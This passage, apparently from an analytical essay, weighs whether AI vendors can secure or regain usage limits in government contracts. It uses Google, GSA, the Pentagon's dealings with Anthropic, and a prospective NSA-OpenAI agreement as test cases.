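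A few cases can still disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. Google's contract shows that a vendor can enter a network early and still not get firm limits. GSA's retreat shows that vendors can win a term back after agencies have adopted their products. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that being the only supplier doesn't guarantee a vendor's terms. The cases don't show how much harder it becomes to win a limit with each year of use, or how many users it takes before winning one is hopeless.

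An NSA contract with OpenAI would be a better test. OpenAI says the NSA can't use its services without a new agreement, so the two would negotiate before adoption. The NSA's main work is surveillance, and it would have several rival vendors to choose from. If the limit on purchased data carries over to the new agreement, negotiating early can protect a term even when the buyer has other choices. If the limit is dropped, having willing rivals probably matters more than timing.
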